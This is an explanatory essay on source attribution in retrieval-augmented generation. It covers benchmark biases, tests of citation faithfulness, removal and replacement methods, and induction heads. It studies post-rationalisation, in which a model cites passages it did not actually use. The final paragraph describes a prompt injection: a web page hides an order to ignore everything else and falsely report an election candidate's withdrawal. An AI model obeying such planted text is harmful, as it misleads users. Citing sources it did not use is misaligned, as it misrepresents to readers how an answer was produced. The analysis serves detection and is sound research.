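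Invented text can favour word matching, because a made-up name occurs in few documents and so identifies them almost perfectly. This is why BM25 did well on CATT. Entity swaps may instead favour gradient methods, because a model has more to learn from a false statement than from a fact already learned in training. Since these biases favour different methods, a ranking from one such benchmark is a poor guide to the ranking on another.

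Retro-generated articles have a different problem. The instructions allowed the writing model to hide an answer in a pun or in the first letters of sentences, and prohibited mentioning the question. An article about architecture might contain the number 1874 without mentioning Skerry. Few readers would accept "According to this article, the Skerry lighthouse opened in 1874", although FakeWiki counts the article as a correct source.

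Anti-documents may favour a method that has seen others like them. ScoringModel's training included anti-documents as wrong answers, all made with the same instructions, while most of the baselines had no training on FakeWiki. ScoringModel could have learned to look for the missing fact, or to detect the vague sentence left when a model deletes that fact. A simple control would be to give the ranker each document without a question or answer. If it can still separate anti-documents from originals, it is detecting the editing. Another check would be to use anti-documents written by people, or by a model with different instructions.

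If the nine models also trained on the anti-documents, as the description of the training text suggests, some of the labels may be wrong. An anti-document that changes a date teaches the model a false date. When the model repeats that date, the anti-document is the real source, but a method that finds it gets no credit.

The 2019 datasets show how to limit such problems. McCoy and colleagues built their sentences from templates so that they could choose nouns that suited every verb. A model could reject the reverse of "The student read the book" just because it is absurd, but "The judge paid the actor" is plausible either way round. Zhang and colleagues discarded about 97% of their candidate sentences automatically, mostly because no natural-sounding rearrangement existed. Annotators then read each remaining sentence without seeing the original and accepted, corrected or rejected it. Five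 people judged whether each pair had the same meaning, and the team kept only the pairs on which at least four agreed.

The fairest way to test attribution is to edit the right and wrong sources equally. If a model rewrites a sentence in the distractor to add shared words, it should also rewrite a sentence in the gold passage without changing the facts, so that signs of editing don't reveal which passage is wrong. Comparing one method's scores across the four cases also cancels much of the difficulty caused by strange text, since the text is about equally strange in all four. Comparisons between methods are less reliable, especially when one was trained on the benchmark's own distractors.

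## Does passing a paraphrase test show that the model used the source?

Passing a paraphrase test shows that a method can match a reworded answer to the passage that supports it, but not that the model used the passage to write the answer. A model can produce the same information from memory.

Suppose a chatbot learned in training why the keeper left Skerry, and would answer "a gale swamped the lantern chamber" with or without any documents. A search also adds Passage 2, which describes the same event in other words, to the chatbot's prompt. A good attribution method links the answer to Passage 2. The link is correct in the sense that Passage 2 supports the answer, and a reader who opens the passage will find the claim confirmed. But it is wrong as an account of how the chatbot produced the answer, because the chatbot would have written the same thing if Passage 2 had been deleted.

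QuoteSum can't test for this, because people, rather than the models under test, wrote its answers.

### Planted words

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the claim and had a causal effect on it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer Berlin from memory, then look for a document that agrees and cite it, which they call post-rationalisation. The output is the same as if the model had taken the answer from the document, so they looked for indirect evidence.

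They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to cite documents:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages, with citations.
2. The researchers copy a cited phrase, usually about four tokens long, to the end of a different document.
3. The model answers again with the altered document in its prompt.
4. If the phrase reappears in the new answer, the researchers check whether the model now cites the altered document for it.

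In one case, researchers added the name "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. Command R+ then cited that passage and two others as sources for who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. Overall, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it came from an unrelated question, 57% when the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

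The abstract's claim that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness" is too strong. The figure is how often the model cited a document that the researchers had altered, which is weak evidence of how many of its ordinary citations are unfaithful. Command R+ also cited three documents per statement on average, so it could add the altered document and still cite the real source.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a stricter version of the test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They added four words from the model's answer to a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original choice. It did so for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets and 3% on a set of web pages. The added words must have caused the change,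 because the prompts were otherwise identical.

Their control experiments also show how easily such a rate can mislead. When they altered a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, and counted any citation of it, the rate was 79% to 90%. Without the added words it was 100%. (Wallat and colleagues counted only citations for the copied phrase, so this doesn't explain their 55%.)

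Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of the moved citations. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and after the change the words were in the altered passage, so the model could have been following that instruction when it cited it. A moved citation also doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model may have taken the answer from the right passage and then placed the citation by matching words.

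The planted words act as a hard distractor for the model's citations, so the test can detect a model that cites by matching words. It would miss a model that answers from memory and then chooses a supporting passage by its meaning.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) reports signs that citing and answering are partly separate processes. Van Dort and Heuss ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on each question, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how much each changed the model's likelihood of beginning a citation. A name shared by the document and the question, such as "Uganda", had a large effect. The model's representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. They conclude that a heuristic that runs in parallel with answer generation can produce the citation. Their irrelevant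 documents were random facts, which would normally lack both the name and the answer. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would test the explanation more directly.

### Removing a passage

A simple causal test is to remove a passage and see whether the model still favours the same answer. This is called leave-one-out. For passage i, the score is

score(i) = ln p(answer | question, all passages) − ln p(answer | question, all passages except i)

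Suppose a model gives the answer "1874" a probability of 0.95 with all three lighthouse passages in the prompt. Without Passage 1, the probability falls to 0.10, so Passage 1 scores ln(0.95 / 0.10) = 2.25. If the model had learned the date in training, the probability might fall only to 0.90, for a score of 0.05. The test doesn't compare wording, so it works the same way for copied and reworded answers.

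Leave-one-out runs the model once on the full prompt and once more for each passage removed, which is slow for long prompts. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) made it more than 300 times faster in some cases. They reused computation for text the runs share, tested whole paragraphs before individual sentences, and used a small model in place of a large one from the same family.

ContextCite, the method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes many sources at once:

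1. Choose random subsets of the sources, usually sentences, keeping each source with a probability of one half.
2. For each subset, compute the probability that the model would give its original answer, and convert it to log-odds.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.
4. Use each source's weight as its score.

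A statement usually depends on only a few sources. The penalty reflects this and keeps the number of runs low. In one example, 32 subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

### When a fact appears twice

Removal tests fail when several passages state the same fact. Suppose we add a fourth passage to the lighthouse pool, so that two passages give the opening date, and the model assigns "1874" a probability of 0.95 when it is given at least one of them and 0.10 when it is given neither. Removing one passage leaves the probability at 0.95, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero.

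ContextCite does better because some of its subsets leave out both copies. Raising the probability from 0.10 to 0.95 adds 5.14 to the log-odds, so the only passage with the date would get a weight of 5.14 (ignoring the penalty). With two copies, each makes a difference only in the half of the subsets that lack the other, so its weight is 2.57. With m copies, the weight of each is 5.14 / 2^(m − 1). Four copies would get 0.64 each, and an irrelevant sentence with a noisy score might outrank them.

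In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined a sample of 154 questions about long PDF documents with charts and tables, drawn from an existing benchmark. For 19.5% of the questions, a required fact also appeared outside the annotated gold source. Many of these copies were reworded, typically as a sentence restating a value from a chart.

The researchers then gave four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, six pages that contained both the gold source and a copy. Of the questions each model had answered correctly, it still got 76% to 94% right with the gold source covered, but only 20% to 53% with every copy covered too. For 41% to 56% of these questions, the model answered correctly when only the gold source was covered but not when the copies were covered too. A test that covered only the gold source would have wrongly suggested that those answers didn't depend on the fact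 in the document. The samples were small (25 to 32 questions per model), but covering an equal area of random text had much less effect.

ContextCite also performed poorly on these pages. It gave the gold source about a third of the score it gave when there was no copy, and the source's average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0.

Removing every copy of the fact shows whether the answer depends on it but, as Yuan and colleagues point out, not which copy the model read. Researchers could give each copy a different false date, such as 1876 in one passage and 1881 in the other, and see which date the answer repeats. But the passages would then contradict each other, which might change how the model reads them.

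Finding the copies is a separate problem, and a method that passes a paraphrase test would help answer a causal question by helping to find them. Yuan and colleagues searched for the key number or phrase and found 88% of the pages with copies, but only a quarter of the pages they retrieved had one, because a figure like "41%" can mean many things. Having a model check each candidate doubled precision to 50% but cut recall from 88% to 47%.

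A model's memory of a fact acts like an extra copy of the source that researchers can't delete. A leave-one-out score near zero could mean that the model used a different passage, that it had two passages with the answer and needed only one, or that it already knew the answer.

### Replacing a fact

*Cited but Unused* avoids part of this problem by changing the fact instead of removing it. The test takes a value, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages, and replaces it with a false one throughout the passages. The model then answers the question again. If it gives the false value, it relied on the passages, and if it repeats the original, it relied on memory. The test discards answers that fit neither case.

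Across five Qwen models and one Llama model, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory. These rates are lower than those of Wallat and colleagues, but their test detects citations that follow planted words, whereas this one detects answers that ignore the passages.

The rate also depends on how far the new date is from the original. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting a date that is two centuries off may be reasonable. Leftover copies of the original date also raise the rate. This model's rate was 18.7% instead of 8.2% in the first version of the test, which left the original dates in the passages' titles.

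The researchers used these labels to check whether other methods can tell the two kinds of claim apart. The table gives each method's AUROC for picking out the claims from memory, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Mean AUROC | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed token, with and without the passages | 0.79 | 0.70–0.88 |
| Whole sentence, with and without the passages | 0.67 | 0.60–0.73 |
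| Leave-one-out, largest effect of one passage | 0.61 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Entailment model | 0.51 | 0.45–0.55 |

The best method compares the model's predictions for only the token that states the date, once with all the passages in the prompt and once with none. If the model gives "1874" a probability of 0.95 with the passages and 0.90 without, the passages barely changed the prediction, so the date probably came from memory. If the probability without them is 0.02, the date probably came from the passages. Averaging over the whole sentence makes this difference harder to see, because the other words are easy to predict with or without the passages.

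Methods that score individual passages had mean AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67. ContextCite, which the researchers ran on one model, scored 0.507, no better than guessing. All of these methods were designed for a different task, which is to estimate how much a passage raises the probability of a claim. A passage can slightly raise the probability of a claim that the model would have made without it.

The smallest model had the highest score, but that score is based on only six claims from memory, and without that model the mean falls from 0.79 to 0.77. A larger problem is that the comparison detects whether a model could produce the date without the passages, not whether it used them. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the date without passages for 220 claims, yet it followed the altered passages on 191 of them. Among those 220 claims, AUROC was only 0.65. If a system used this method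 to flag claims from memory, more than half of its flags would be wrong on every model tested.

The entailment model failed to detect whether the cited passages supported the answers, so its score is little evidence of whether a passage can support an answer without the model having used it. *Cited but Unused* explains the result by saying that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so a check for support always passes. That is a good argument about ordinary use, but it doesn't describe this experiment. The altered passages contradicted every answer from memory, and for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cited passage contained the model's date in none of 35 cases. A careful check for support should have caught these mismatches.

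The replacement test also creates a conflict between the passages and the model's memory, which is rare with ordinary documents. Usually the two agree, and either would be enough to produce the answer. A model that gives the false date when they conflict may still rely on memory when they agree.

### Two ways of copying

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that language models have separate attention heads for copying tokens and for carrying the meaning of whole words. This is another reason not to generalise from copied spans.

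To find heads that copy text, the researchers gave a model the same sequence twice, stopping just before the end of the repeat. They copied one head's output into a second run where the first half of the text was different, so there was nothing to copy. If this made the next token of a random string more likely, the head was copying tokens. To find heads that carry whole words, they used names made of several tokens and gave the model the first token. For "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", they measured whether a head's output just before "w" made "ax" more likely one step later, which would mean the head carried more than the next token.

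They then disabled the highest-ranked heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with an average, and had the model repeat or transform lists of ten words. The results for Llama-2-7b were:

| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense strings | fails | little change |
| Copy English words | little change | little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | little change | much worse |

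With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased text it should have copied. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and left out a phrase. Llama-3-8b rewrote a four-line Python loop as one line that does the same thing. Two other models showed a similar division, though disabling token heads had a less clear effect in one of them, Pythia.

The model can still copy ordinary English when either set of heads is disabled, because it can use the other set. As with duplicated evidence, the lack of a visible effect from disabling one set doesn't mean the model wasn't using it.

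An attribution method that reads a model's attention or hidden states may therefore be picking up only the token route. Such a method would trace copied spans well but miss the source when the model rewords a passage, even though information still flows from the passage to the answer. Layer 0's high accuracy on QuoteSum shows that matching tokens is enough to trace many copied spans. Buchmann and Gurevych's attention scores also fit this account, since averaging over all of Qwen3-32B's heads missed most sources of yes-or-no answers, while weighting the heads found most of them. However, Feucht and colleagues didn't test attribution, and their task of repeating a list of words is far simpler than answering a question from documents. A useful follow-up would test whether attention from the concept heads alone finds the sources of reworded answers.

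### When support is enough

Someone who only wants to check a claim may not care where the model got it. A nurse who looks up a dose needs a citation to a page that supports the answer, and that page is just as useful if the number came from the model's training. For this purpose, a benchmark only needs to measure whether the cited source supports the answer. A thorough paraphrase test improves such a benchmark by showing whether a method can find support that is worded differently from the answer.

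Requiring models to cite only sources they used could make citations less helpful. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should omit the citation or name its own memory as the source. Omitting the citation would be honest but would deprive the reader of a passage they need. A system could instead cite the passage as support and separately state that the answer came from memory, if there were a reliable way to tell that it had.

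Wallat and colleagues reply that readers often can't check a legal or medical document, so they rely on the reputation of the source. I find this only partly convincing as an objection to support-based citations, because if a reputable guideline supports the claim, its reputation counts in the claim's favour whether or not the model used it.

It has more force for a system as a whole. If the guideline changes and the model keeps giving the old dose from memory, last year's good support scores would not have predicted the failure, although checking the new answer against the new guideline could catch it.

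Developers tracing an error, such as a misread passage, need to know what the model used, because no passage supports the mistake. Knowing what the model used can also help check its answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B judged its own answers more accurately when it saw only the sources that ContextCite ranked highest than when it saw the whole context.

The need to know whether a model used a source is clearest when someone has tampered with a document. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, such as an order to ignore everything else and report that a candidate has dropped out of an election. In tests with two kinds of hidden instruction, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A method that looks for text supporting the answer could miss the instruction, because an instruction can change an answer without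 containing evidence for it.
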